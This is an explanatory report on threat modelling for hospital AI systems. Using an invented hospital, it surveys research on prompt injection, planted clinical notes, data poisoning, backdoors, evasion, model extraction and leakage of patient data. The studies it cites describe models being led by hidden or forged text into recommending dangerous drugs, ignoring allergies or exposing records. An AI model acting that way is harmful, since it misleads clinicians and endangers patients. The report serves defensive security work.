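# Threat modelling for hospital AI: governance and cybersecurity controls

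## Hospital AI systems and the people who might attack them

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort X-rays, predict which patients will get worse, write up consultations and process incoming paperwork. At the centre of each such system is a model, a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. A language model takes in and produces text, and one sits behind most clinical chatbots and note-writing tools. These systems handle patient data and influence care, so someone may want to attack them. A hospital can prepare by building a threat model: a structured account of a system's assets, possible attackers, routes of attack, consequences and controls. (The word "model" there has its everyday sense and nothing to do with AI.)

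The systems are already common. In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% used generative AI inside their electronic health record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The electronic health record, or EHR, is a hospital's main system for patient data and orders. Among US hospitals that run the Epic EHR, nearly two-thirds had adopted tools that draft notes from the conversation in the consulting room, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). ASPR (2026), the preparedness arm of the US health department, calls every new model that touches patient data a new attack surface, meaning another place where an attacker can try to get in. (ASPR's own term for AI is "Super Intelligence".)

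### An invented hospital

The example throughout is an invented hospital with 400 beds and two AI systems. The first, a referral assistant, is a language model that reads faxes and patient records and drafts summaries for clinicians. It can propose orders, such as a scan or a blood test, but cannot place them. It handles 10,000 requests a day. A request is one input to the model and the answer it returns, so a single fax can lead to several requests. The second system is a chest X-ray triage model, which marks images that look urgent so that a radiologist opens them sooner. The hospital accesses this model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to use another.

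Faxes are a realistic input to a hospital AI system. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of US hospitals received patient information by mail or fax at least sometimes in 2025, and 73% sent it that way. The University of Pennsylvania's health system processes 8,000 to 9,000 faxes a day and has built an AI-assisted system to file them into the EHR (Penn Medicine, *‘Really, faxes?’*, 2025).

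### From fax to health record

Suppose a family doctor's office faxes the invented hospital a referral for a patient with chest pain. The fax server saves the pages as an image, and character-recognition software turns the image into text. Handwriting and poor scans make this conversion difficult. The University of Michigan's *Scaling Secure OCR for High-Volume Clinical Fax Processing* describes software at Michigan Medicine that reads about 2,000 faxes a day and passes only the doubtful passages to a model that can interpret images. The invented hospital then saves the image and text in a document store, so anyone who knows the fax number can add a page to that store.

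A small program watches the store and forwards each new document. For example, Stanford Health Care (2023) built a connector that monitors the fax queue, submits each incoming fax to a model on Google Cloud, and uses the answer to route the referral to an urgent or a routine queue. The connecting program needs its own credentials because no person logs in each time. These credentials, which may be a service account, key, token or certificate, are called non-human identities.

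In the invented hospital the request next passes through an API gateway, a server that all requests to the model must cross and that can check identity, format, volume and content. Behind it lies the inference endpoint, the network address at which the deployed model receives inputs and returns outputs. ("Inference" means running a trained model on new input.)

The endpoint receives the hospital's standing instructions for the model to summarise the referral and flag anything urgent, followed by the text of the fax. The assistant also looks up the patient's medication list and recent results in the EHR through FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health records between software systems over an API. Fetching documents and adding them to a language model's input is called retrieval. An AI system that can call tools and act, even if only to query records, is called an AI agent, so the referral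 assistant is a limited one. The input now contains a good deal of protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for identifiable patient data.

The model returns a draft summary and may also propose an order for an ultrasound of the heart. A clinician reads the draft next to the fax, corrects it and signs it. The summary enters the EHR only after the clinician has signed it, and the clinician places any order personally.

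The data has now crossed several trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the hospital trusts to different degrees. The fax line is the clearest example, because text from strangers enters the system there. Another boundary lies between the model's output and the patient record, where the next doctor will rely on text the model wrote.

### From X-ray machine to worklist

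The image takes a shorter path, from the X-ray machine to the picture archive, which forwards a copy to the triage model. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the same route for CT scans, which go to an AI server in the standard medical image format and come back as annotated images or structured reports. The invented hospital's model returns an urgency label, which changes the order of the radiologists' worklist.

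Changi General Hospital in Singapore has a working version, which sorts chest X-rays into normal, non-urgent, urgent and critical according to ten findings (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). A collapsed lung, for example, counts as critical. A radiologist still reports every image, so the label mainly affects how soon they read it.

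At a Singapore clinic that uses the same software, an attending doctor may act on an image marked "normal" before any radiologist has reported it, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. The radiologist's report follows by the next day, while images marked "abnormal" get priority for a same-day report. A false "normal" could therefore delay a sick patient's diagnosis by a day, even though a radiologist checks every image.

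### What attackers want and where they start

Money is the obvious motive. Criminals can lock a hospital's systems and demand payment (ransomware), or steal PHI and sell it. Fraud is harder to notice. A false detail in a summary might support a bill for care that nobody gave, or a prescription for a drug that somebody wants to resell. Some attackers want disruption for its own sake or on behalf of a government. Others may target a single person, and would only need to change one allergy record or move one X-ray to the bottom of the reading queue.

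An attacker's starting access matters more than their motive when choosing controls. An outsider has no account and can only try public-facing systems: the patient portal, staff email, a fax number, or an inference endpoint accidentally exposed to the internet. If the endpoint responds, the outsider can attempt model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. This mostly threatens the model's owner.

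A patient or document sender also lacks an account, but the hospital accepts text from them. The main worry is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as instructions when it should treat it as data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish direct injection, which a user types, from indirect injection, which sits in a document or website that the model reads. They note that imported clinical notes could carry such text into a system connected to the EHR. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), or HSCC guide, rates indirect injection as particularly dangerous in healthcare because clinical work routinely takes in faxes, outside records and portal messages that the hospital does not control. The sender might only want to jump the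 queue for an appointment, or might be innocent if somebody else tampered with the document earlier.

Staff members already have valid accounts and know how the work is done. One of them might ask the referral assistant about a neighbour's records, or type instructions meant to get around its limits. A thief with a stolen staff account has the same permissions, and the hospital's systems will at first identify the thief as the employee. In an article for hospital trustees, Alabdulkarim (2026) describes staff under pressure as frequent targets of credential theft and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords).

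Of the possible attackers, suppliers start with the deepest access to a hospital's AI systems. A hospital that buys one application may depend on five companies. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes products in which separate firms provide the underlying model, the cloud platform, the data processing for further training and the API gateway. A dishonest employee at any of these companies, or an intruder in its network, can reach the system before encountering the hospital's own defences. One method of attack is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model trains on or retrieves so that its outputs change. Goh and colleagues warn that a model poisoned before delivery can look the same as a sound one under standard tests.

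### What differs from ordinary IT security

Many of these threats, such as stolen passwords, careless suppliers and exposed servers, were familiar to hospital security teams long before AI. The usual defences still apply, but AI changes three things.

An attacker can alter what a model does through its inputs alone. Ordinary software has a similar problem when someone enters a database command into a web form, but programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and a stranger's fax as one stream of text. Marking where the fax begins and ends makes the model less likely to mistake its contents for instructions, but doesn't rule it out. Models that read images are vulnerable to evasion, in which someone alters an image so that the model misreads it. Neither attack requires a break-in or changes the software. Poisoning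 lasts longer because the corrupted material stays in the model or the document store and can affect every later request that uses it.

A wrong output can also look normal, which makes this kind of attack harder to notice than ransomware. A summary that leaves out a blood thinner reads as smoothly as any other, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that harmful outputs from a manipulated system "may not be immediately apparent to clinicians". Language models make fluent mistakes without any attacker, so even a clinician who catches the omission has little reason to suspect an attack. The same is true of the X-ray model. In the study by Sridharan and colleagues, which involved no attack, radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of 1,054 cases and added one that it had not flagged in 3.1%. Radiologists who are used to correcting the AI would probably take a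 single manipulated result for another ordinary error.

The standard response to a compromised computer is to disconnect it from the network, but Alabdulkarim points out that isolating a hospital system may protect data and still delay care. The Singapore figures suggest that losing AI triage would slow the reporting of critical X-rays. For 28 such X-rays, the mean time to a finished report was 711 minutes when radiologists worked in order of arrival and about 42 minutes with AI. Those numbers overstate what a patient would lose if triage went down. The times were measured from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so they don't show how long any patient waited, and the faster session also included a tool that helped write the reports.

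For referrals, losing the AI mostly means more work for staff. Penn Medicine cut the time it takes to handle a fax from about two minutes to 40 seconds, so every 1,000 faxes that go back to manual handling take about 22 extra hours of staff time. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also warns that staff who rely on a system for long enough may lose the skill to work without it. A hospital therefore needs a plan for working without its AI before it can safely plan to switch the AI off.

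### AI as a target and AI as a tool

The subject here is attacks on a hospital's own AI models, the data they use and the software around them. News about AI and cybersecurity often concerns attackers who use AI, whose target may be an ordinary mailbox. Alabdulkarim notes that AI-powered phishing lets attackers go after hospital staff at scale and with growing sophistication.

An attacker can use AI and target a hospital's AI in the same incident. A criminal might use a language model to write a phishing email that steals a nurse's password, then log in as the nurse and try to make the referral assistant disclose records. Email filtering and staff training address the phishing. Whether the criminal then gets the records depends on what the assistant will do for someone using a nurse's account, and the hospital can limit that however the criminal got the password.

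### Two programmes that grew up apart

AI security and hospital IT security have often run as separate programmes, largely because different people brought the systems in. *The HALO Model* observes that AI models often originate in analytic teams with few ties to the clinicians and operational staff who will rely on them, while compliance teams frequently lack ways to assess security once a model is in use. The programmes also address different questions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council defines AI governance as covering whether a hospital should use a system and whether its decisions are fair and accurate, and AI cyber governance as the part that covers whether the system is secure and resilient. A team can test accuracy on last year's patients, and do it well, without considering a malicious fax. Some AI also arrives through automatic updates to software the hospital already owns,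 so no purchase prompts a review. Alabdulkarim advises boards to stop treating AI as a standalone innovation effort and make it part of the organisation's cybersecurity strategy. In the invented hospital, the security team would guard the fax server and the AI team would score the summaries, but neither would be responsible for checking whether text in a fax can manipulate the summary.

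## Attacks on clinical AI and the evidence for them

Prompt injection needs the least access of the attacks a hospital has to plan for. The attacker only has to get text into the model's input, which anyone with the invented hospital's fax number can do. It is harder to say how often such text works, because published attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks that achieved the attacker's goal) range from 0.5% to 100% for individual models, largely because researchers have measured different things. The evidence on other attacks is thinner, and much of it comes from outside medicine.

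### Prompt injection in medical advice

One of the highest figures comes from Lee, Jun and colleagues' 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice and an attacker tries to make it give a specific harmful recommendation. These recommendations ranged from fairly mild, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, to extremely dangerous, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

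Each dialogue had six turns. Software added hidden text to the patient's message at the third turn, and the researchers checked whether the model made the harmful recommendation at the fourth. The hidden text used the patient's details to make the milder recommendations seem reasonable, and cited invented studies and guidelines for the most dangerous ones.

Lee and colleagues ran every scenario three times with the injection and three times without it on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. That made 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 (94.4%), while the models gave the harmful advice in only 4 controls (3.7%). All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide every time. In 75 of the injected dialogues the harmful advice was still there at the sixth turn,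 after the patient had asked about safety. (The paper gives 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but it seems to swap two harm categories. Its own list of scenarios implies 42 of 45, or 93.3%, so little changes.)

A small follow-up study tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five injected runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four, while none did so in the control runs. These 14 successes in 15 runs show that the attack can work on large models, but not how often it would work with other drugs or wording.

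The study also makes the strong assumption that the attacker can already change a patient's messages before they reach the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. Code with that much control over the browser could probably rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen directly. The 94.4% therefore describes how models behave once hostile text is in the user's message, not how easily an outsider could put it there. No clinician reviewed the advice in the study, whereas a clinician at the invented hospital reads every draft next to the fax.

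### Why a public competition found much lower rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the hospital's fax problem. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents through outside content such as an email, a web page or a file. The agents' jobs included some in healthcare. To win, an attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user.

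The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The small, old models in the main medical study do not seem to fully explain the gap, because the competition also tested all three of that study's flagship models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five times in the thalidomide scenario but 8.5% of the time in the competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four times out of five in the scenario and 1.0% of the time in the competition.

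Much of the difference comes from how the studies counted attempts. Lee and colleagues prepared an attack and then repeated it, while Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including rough drafts and failed ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate rose to between 2.5% and 53%, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%.

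Counting can't fully explain the difference, because the 2.5% is for Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted nearly every attack even when attacks were replayed. The competition's attackers also had a harder task, since they had to cause an action and hide it, while Lee and colleagues only needed to elicit bad advice. The hostile text was also in outside content, which many agents trust less than a message from their user.

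A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attempts take little effort. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. By the end, participants had successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

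However, the competitors had advantages that someone faxing a referral to the invented hospital would lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action to trigger, and saw the agent's response after each try. The fax sender sees none of this and might learn only weeks later whether the appointment came early. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

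### Agents that handle medical tasks

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces from 14 fields, including medicine. The medical agents diagnosed patients, planned treatment and prepared bills. An automated attacker looked for ways to make them do harm, and a program checked the resulting records to see whether each attack had succeeded.

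Across the eight agents in the main comparison, indirect attacks on medical tasks succeeded 19.1% to 65.9% of the time. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded 30.4% to 81.0% of the time. These figures resemble the competition's replay results more than its overall rates because Chen and colleagues also kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent, such as one running GPT-5.1.

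Results for particular goals are more useful to a hospital than the averages. The table gives the success rate of indirect attacks on three of the agents. Chen and colleagues tested one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, in addition to the main eight.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a more expensive drug | 86.2% | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Order a more expensive test | 84.6% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
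| Change the diagnosis | 50.0% | 75.0% | 10.7% |
| Ignore an allergy | 10.0% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Expose patient details unnecessarily | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Order a plainly excessive number of tests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All medical goals | 37.5% | 49.1% | 16.6% |

The attacks worked best when a doctor might reasonably have chosen the harmful action. None of the three agents would order an absurd number of tests, but two of them usually accepted a costlier test. This is a problem for the invented hospital because the clinician who checks the referral assistant's proposals is also most likely to miss an order that looks defensible.

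The most resistant agent overall was the worst of the three at respecting allergies, so an overall score can mask a specific weakness. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues openly told agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, and on average about 47% of those requests succeeded.

The agent framework, the software around the model, made less difference on medical tasks than across all 14 fields. Across all fields, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in one framework and 35.6% in another. On medical tasks, they succeeded 47.2% and 48.2% of the time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests, so a hospital would need results for the version it runs.

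### Hostile text that reads like a clinical note

A malicious document doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one passage to the end of a patient's record and measured how often the model switched from a correct medical decision to the wrong one the attacker wanted. Some passages gave the model orders, while others only argued for the wrong answer, as a colleague might.

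One study tested the effect of a planted passage on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, both alone and in systems where several copies of a model discuss the case. On exam-style clinical questions, the attack changed 28.7% of the correct answers from Qwen alone and 52.2% of those from Llama alone. Discussion didn't reliably help. In one multi-agent system, the rate for Llama rose to 60.9% because every participant had read the same planted passage. Most of the participants agreed on a wrong answer in almost two-thirds of cases, compared with one in five without an attack.

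A note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists was the hardest planted passage to stop. Even with the best existing defence against it, the note succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Such defences mostly look for instructions, and the note contained none. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed a planted passage to check that passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time. The models had enough medical knowledge to spot the problem but didn't apply it when making the decision.

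Free-text answers showed a similar weakness in tests using *MPIB* (2026), a set of test cases that includes unsafe recommendations hidden in retrieved documents, such as a fake update to a guideline. Without a defence, 26.5% to 33.3% of the answers were harmful, as graded by a language model.

This study is the closest evidence on attacks against the referral assistant. A forged letter saying that a cardiologist has already ruled out heart disease would look like thousands of genuine letters. The study starts with the text already in the record, but an attacker could easily put it there through the invented hospital's fax line. The study also tested fairly small models, and larger ones may resist such attacks better.

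### Data poisoning

Poisoning takes more patience, because the attacker has to get corrupted material into a dataset before developers train a model on it, then wait for a hospital to use the model. Language models are trained partly on text from the web, so publishing false medical pages may be enough. Poisoning a model trained on a hospital's own records requires someone who can add to those records, which many employees do as part of their job.

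Alber and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning as little as 0.001% of a medical language model's training data, about one word in every 100,000, can lead it to spread dangerous medical errors, according to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026). The corrupted models still passed standard performance tests.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) brings together 41 security studies. Many of them concern backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Researchers got image models to misread 70% to 95% of inputs containing the trigger by putting 100 to 500 poisoned images in the training set. With 250 to 500 poisoned samples, language models produced the attacker's chosen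 behaviour 60% to 80% of the time.

The success of a poisoning attack depended more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the training data. Attacking an image model took roughly 200 to 400 of them whether the model trained on 10,000 images or a million, so a developer can't dilute the attack by collecting more clean data. These results were measured mostly on general benchmarks, such as photographs of everyday objects, and only some of the experiments used medical images. The same numbers could plausibly hold for a hospital's chest X-rays, but this is an inference.

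The rest of the analysis consists of eight scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues constructed themselves. In one, an insider with access to the picture archive adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia detector starts to miss cases in one group of patients. In another, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI note-writing tools accurately record the visits, and the health system later trains its models on the notes.

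Abtahi and colleagues label all eight scenarios as hypothetical and rate their own confidence in the second as low. Their estimate that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is also expert judgement, because they had no real cases to measure. The first scenario is worth considering for any hospital that trains a model on its own images. The second would require hundreds of people to keep a secret for a year, and there are easier ways to harm a hospital.

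The invented hospital trains neither of its models, so poisoned training data could reach it only through a supplier. It is directly exposed to false documents that its assistant retrieves, and in that case poisoning and indirect injection are much the same attack.

### Evasion and model extraction

An evasion attack on the chest X-ray model would alter an image too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) explains that the usual methods use the model's own mathematics to find the small changes that affect its answer most. This requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can try model extraction first, work out the changes on the copy and then use them on the original, because an image that fools one model often fools a similar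 one.

Gerhart and Iyangar also ran experiments on photographs of skin lesions. Training a model on altered images cut the success of evasion attacks by 58%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 12%. Adding filters that clean up each image before the model processes it brought the share of blocked attacks to 72%. The paper doesn't give the success rate before the defences, so it is unclear how many altered images got through in either case. The attackers in the experiments mostly had full knowledge of the model, which few real attackers would have. These limits make the study weak evidence about chest X-rays in a working hospital, though it illustrates that protection can reduce accuracy.

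The harder step for an attacker would probably be reaching the image on its way to the model. Someone who can alter the image there could also delete it, swap it with another patient's or change the urgency label afterwards, without knowing anything about AI. Evasion would be harder to notice, because the radiologist would open an image that looks right. The likely harm is delay, as with any false result from the triage model.

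To extract a model, an attacker needs access to its inference endpoint and enough queries to learn from the answers. Gerhart and Iyangar cite a 2016 demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues, who copied models on commercial cloud services using only the answers to their queries. This shows that the method works, but not how many queries it would take to copy a current clinical model. A hospital's main concern is what an attacker could do with the copy, such as prepare evasion attacks or, if the model was trained on patient records, try to recover them.

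### Leakage of patient data

Models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. Aroua and colleagues describe how an attacker can look for such passages by generating a large amount of text from the model and selecting the passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a second, reference model does. Unusual sequences are more likely to turn up than common ones. In medical records, unusual sequences often belong to patients with rare diseases, who are also the easiest to identify.

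Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker tries to establish only whether a particular record was in the training data. This can still reveal a diagnosis, for example if the model was trained only on records from an HIV clinic. Researchers score the attack by the probability that it ranks a record from the training data above one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Aroua and colleagues report scores near 0.9 against small models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised dataset), but about 0.5 against large general models. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own notes therefore takes on much more of this risk than one that rents a large model.

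The referral assistant has a more immediate problem because it fetches current patient records while it works, so an attacker who can manipulate it doesn't need to recover anything from its training. Aroua and colleagues warn that poor separation between sessions can show one patient's details to another user, and that an attacker can gradually copy a retrieval store through repeated questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, indirect attacks never made a GPT-5.4 agent expose unnecessary patient details, but they succeeded 56.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Privacy was still one of the better-defended areas for most of the agents they tested.

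### Supply-chain compromise

A supply-chain attacker must get into a supplier's systems or publish something that a supplier will download. Aroua and colleagues describe research in which models from a public repository performed normally on benchmarks but contained backdoors that a medical code or a phrase about symptoms could trigger. Other researchers have hidden backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for a task. Because developers share and combine adapters, one malicious file could end up in many applications. The repositories still have few automatic checks for such backdoors.

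Attackers can also target the text that comes with an agent's tools, which includes tool descriptions and skills, the packaged instructions that an agent may load for particular jobs. Chen and colleagues planted attacks in both. Across all the fields they tested, 83.3% of the attacks hidden in skills and 63.4% of those hidden in tool descriptions succeeded against an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 26.7% of those in ordinary content such as emails. The agent apparently treated whatever came with its own software as trustworthy. Only 21.1% of the attacks in tool descriptions succeeded against one agent built on a different framework, OpenClaw, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

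These are all laboratory results. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned vendor model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, but this estimate comes from another of their constructed scenarios. The number of institutions that could be affected is still a good reason to take the threat seriously, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

### What real attackers have done

Most real intrusions in healthcare have involved ordinary IT systems. According to Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), the 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. Their paper, *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, examines what such attackers do and whether the same methods would reach clinical AI.

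The study drew mainly on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against ordinary IT systems. The study selected 44 entries with a confirmed link to attacks on healthcare: 25 groups, 14 families of malicious software and 5 campaigns. Listing every technique under each entry produced 1,214 records covering 333 different techniques. The study then looked for counterparts in MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

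Rahi and colleagues conclude that the same attackers can reach clinical AI with the methods they already use. Stolen or misused accounts are the clearest example. They appear under 12 of the 44 entries, and MITRE links this technique to attacks on AI.

The argument is sensible, but the records support only part of it. MITRE publishes links to AI attacks for 33 of the 333 techniques, and Rahi and colleagues inferred the rest by matching broad categories. The records also include everything a group has done anywhere, so a listed technique may never have been used against a hospital. Some counts differ between the paper's text and tables. Most importantly, a link between two catalogues shows that an attacker could use a technique against AI, but it doesn't show that any of the 44 groups has done so.

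The study's account of change over time is much weaker. Rahi and colleagues report that techniques for first getting into a network fell from 9.0% of the total in 2017 to zero in 2024, and techniques for keeping access fell from 11.2% to zero. They read this as a shift towards stealth. But they dated each technique by when MITRE created the catalogue entry for the earliest attacker associated with it, so a method that criminals had used for a decade would count as new in the year MITRE first catalogued one of its users.

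The zeros may be there because each technique gets only one first year and the dataset contains just 15 techniques for getting in, so all of them could already have been dated by 2024. Intruders hadn't stopped breaking in. Rahi and colleagues acknowledge that their dates reflect the pace of publication as much as any change in behaviour. This trend therefore doesn't justify a hospital moving money away from keeping intruders out. The count of attackers who use valid accounts still stands, because it doesn't depend on the dates.

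Rahi and colleagues report no observed attack on a clinical AI system, and Abtahi and colleagues say their scenarios are not documented incidents. Neither group set out to count real attacks on clinical AI, so their work doesn't show how many have occurred, or that none have. Attacks would also be hard to count, because a hospital that mistakes a manipulated summary for an ordinary error has no reason to report it.

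## Building a threat model for a hospital AI system

Few attacks on clinical AI are known, so a hospital has to work out for itself how someone could harm its systems. Threat modelling records that reasoning so that other people can check it. Jaal (2024), in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, describes Microsoft's version in five steps: define the security requirements, diagram the system, identify the threats, reduce them, and confirm that the fixes work. A hospital also needs to score the threats to decide which to spend money on first, and to decide who will sign off on the risk that remains.

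Threat modelling is done mostly through discussion. Jaal and Bahsi describe it as joint brainstorming by system owners, architects and security analysts, and prefer a simple method that all participants can follow (*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*). A hospital should also include a clinician who uses the system, because a security analyst can't judge whether a missing blood thinner is a minor problem or an emergency.

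### Scope and assets

The invented hospital's threat model covers the referral assistant from the fax number to the signed summary in the EHR, including the connecting program, the gateway, the model and the supplier's updates. It leaves out the chest X-ray model, which has different inputs and needs its own threat model. It also leaves out the rest of the EHR, which the security team already covers. The threat model lists the model's version and three assumptions: a clinician signs every summary, the assistant cannot place orders, and the hospital does not train the model. If any of these changes, the threat model is out of date.

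The next step is to list the assets, the things worth protecting. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) built a threat model for an AI agent that writes medical reports, starting with everything the agent could reach. This gave four assets: patient records, the correctness of the report, hidden context such as the agent's standing instructions, and the collection of reference X-rays the agent consults. Kearns considers the correctness of the report the asset most specific to clinical use.

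The referral assistant's assets are the patient records, the accuracy of summaries and proposed orders, the document store, the standing instructions, the software's credentials, and the hospital's ability to process referrals on time. An ordinary inventory of servers and databases would omit the accuracy of the summaries, even though inaccurate summaries could do patients the most harm.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

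A data-flow diagram shows where data enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. It has four kinds of symbol: external entities (people or outside services), processes, data stores, and arrows for the flows between them. For the referral assistant, the external entities are the senders, the staff and the supplier. The processes are the fax server, the connecting program, the gateway, the model and the screen on which clinicians review drafts. The data stores are the document store, the EHR and the logs. Most of the arrows show the fax's path, but one runs from the supplier to the model, for updates.

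The diagram has to show how the system actually works. In the application that Kearns studied, the database and the user interface both enforced access rules as designed. But the software assembled the agent's input from copies of the data on the user's own device, where a logged-in user could change them with a common interception tool. Attacks that bypassed the rules this way succeeded 59% of the time across five models. Kearns closed the route by assembling the input on the server. Drawing an arrow from the user's device to the model would probably have revealed the problem.

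The referral assistant has six trust boundaries:

- The fax line separates the sender from the fax server, and a letterhead doesn't prove who sent the page.
- Between the document store and the model's input, text from strangers joins the hospital's own instructions.
- Between the assistant and the EHR, queries go one way and PHI comes back, under a non-human identity instead of a clinician's login.
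- Between the hospital and the supplier, an update can change how the model behaves.
- Between staff and the assistant, a valid account may be in the wrong hands.
- Between the draft and the patient record, the only check is a clinician's review and signature.

Jaal and Bahsi treat everything inside a boundary as trusted and analyse only the elements that exchange data across one. This saves effort with ordinary software but can mislead a team that works with language models. A stranger's fax is no more trustworthy once it reaches the hospital's document store, and neither is an outside letter that staff imported into the EHR years ago. The team should therefore label each arrow with both the system it comes from and the people who could have written its contents.

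### Attackers and their access

A useful description of an attacker states what they can and can't do. Kearns tested three attackers: a logged-in user who alters requests, someone who can write in the free-text fields of a patient's record, and someone who can add to the agent's reference collection. None of them could see inside the model or get into the application server.

The hypothetical hospital's threat model includes several possible attackers: someone who sends it documents, a staff member or thief with a valid account, and an insider at the supplier. It also includes an intruder in the hospital's network, who may find the keys that the hospital's programs use.

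Real attacks are good reason to include the thief and the intruder. Besides the use of valid accounts, the record compiled by Rahi and colleagues lists attacks on public-facing applications in 15 of its 44 entries and malicious attachments in 11. The document sender belongs on the list because a fax number is easy to get, although there is no comparable record for this attacker.

### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 to help software developers find common attacks. The name comes from the initials of six classes of threat, all of which apply to the referral assistant:

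- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. A criminal forges a letter from a real practice, or logs in as a nurse.
- Tampering means changing data or software without permission. Instructions in a fax alter the summary, or a supplier's update contains a backdoor.
- Repudiation means denying an action. If a false drug appears in a record and the logs are poor, nobody can show whether the sender, the model or the clinician put it there.
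- Information disclosure means revealing data to someone who shouldn't see it. The assistant puts another patient's details in a summary.
- Denial of service means using up the resources that a service needs. Thousands of junk faxes hold up the real referrals.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one isn't supposed to have. An intruder steals the assistant's key and can then read every record that the assistant can.

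The team goes through the diagram one element at a time and asks which threat classes apply. All six apply to a process. A data store is open to tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. A data flow is open to the same classes except repudiation. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity.

The choice of symbol therefore affects the result. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier studies that drew the AI model as an external entity, because this excludes tampering with or theft of the model. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with a rented model, because it looks like an outside service. The hospital should draw the model as a process even if another company runs it.

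Jaal and Bahsi adapted STRIDE to a hypothetical healthcare system in which home sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen, and a model built by the hospital makes predictions from the readings. They found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. The attacks specific to machine learning fitted STRIDE's existing categories well. For instance, tampering on the path that carries patient data to the model includes evasion, while disclosure on that path is ordinary eavesdropping.

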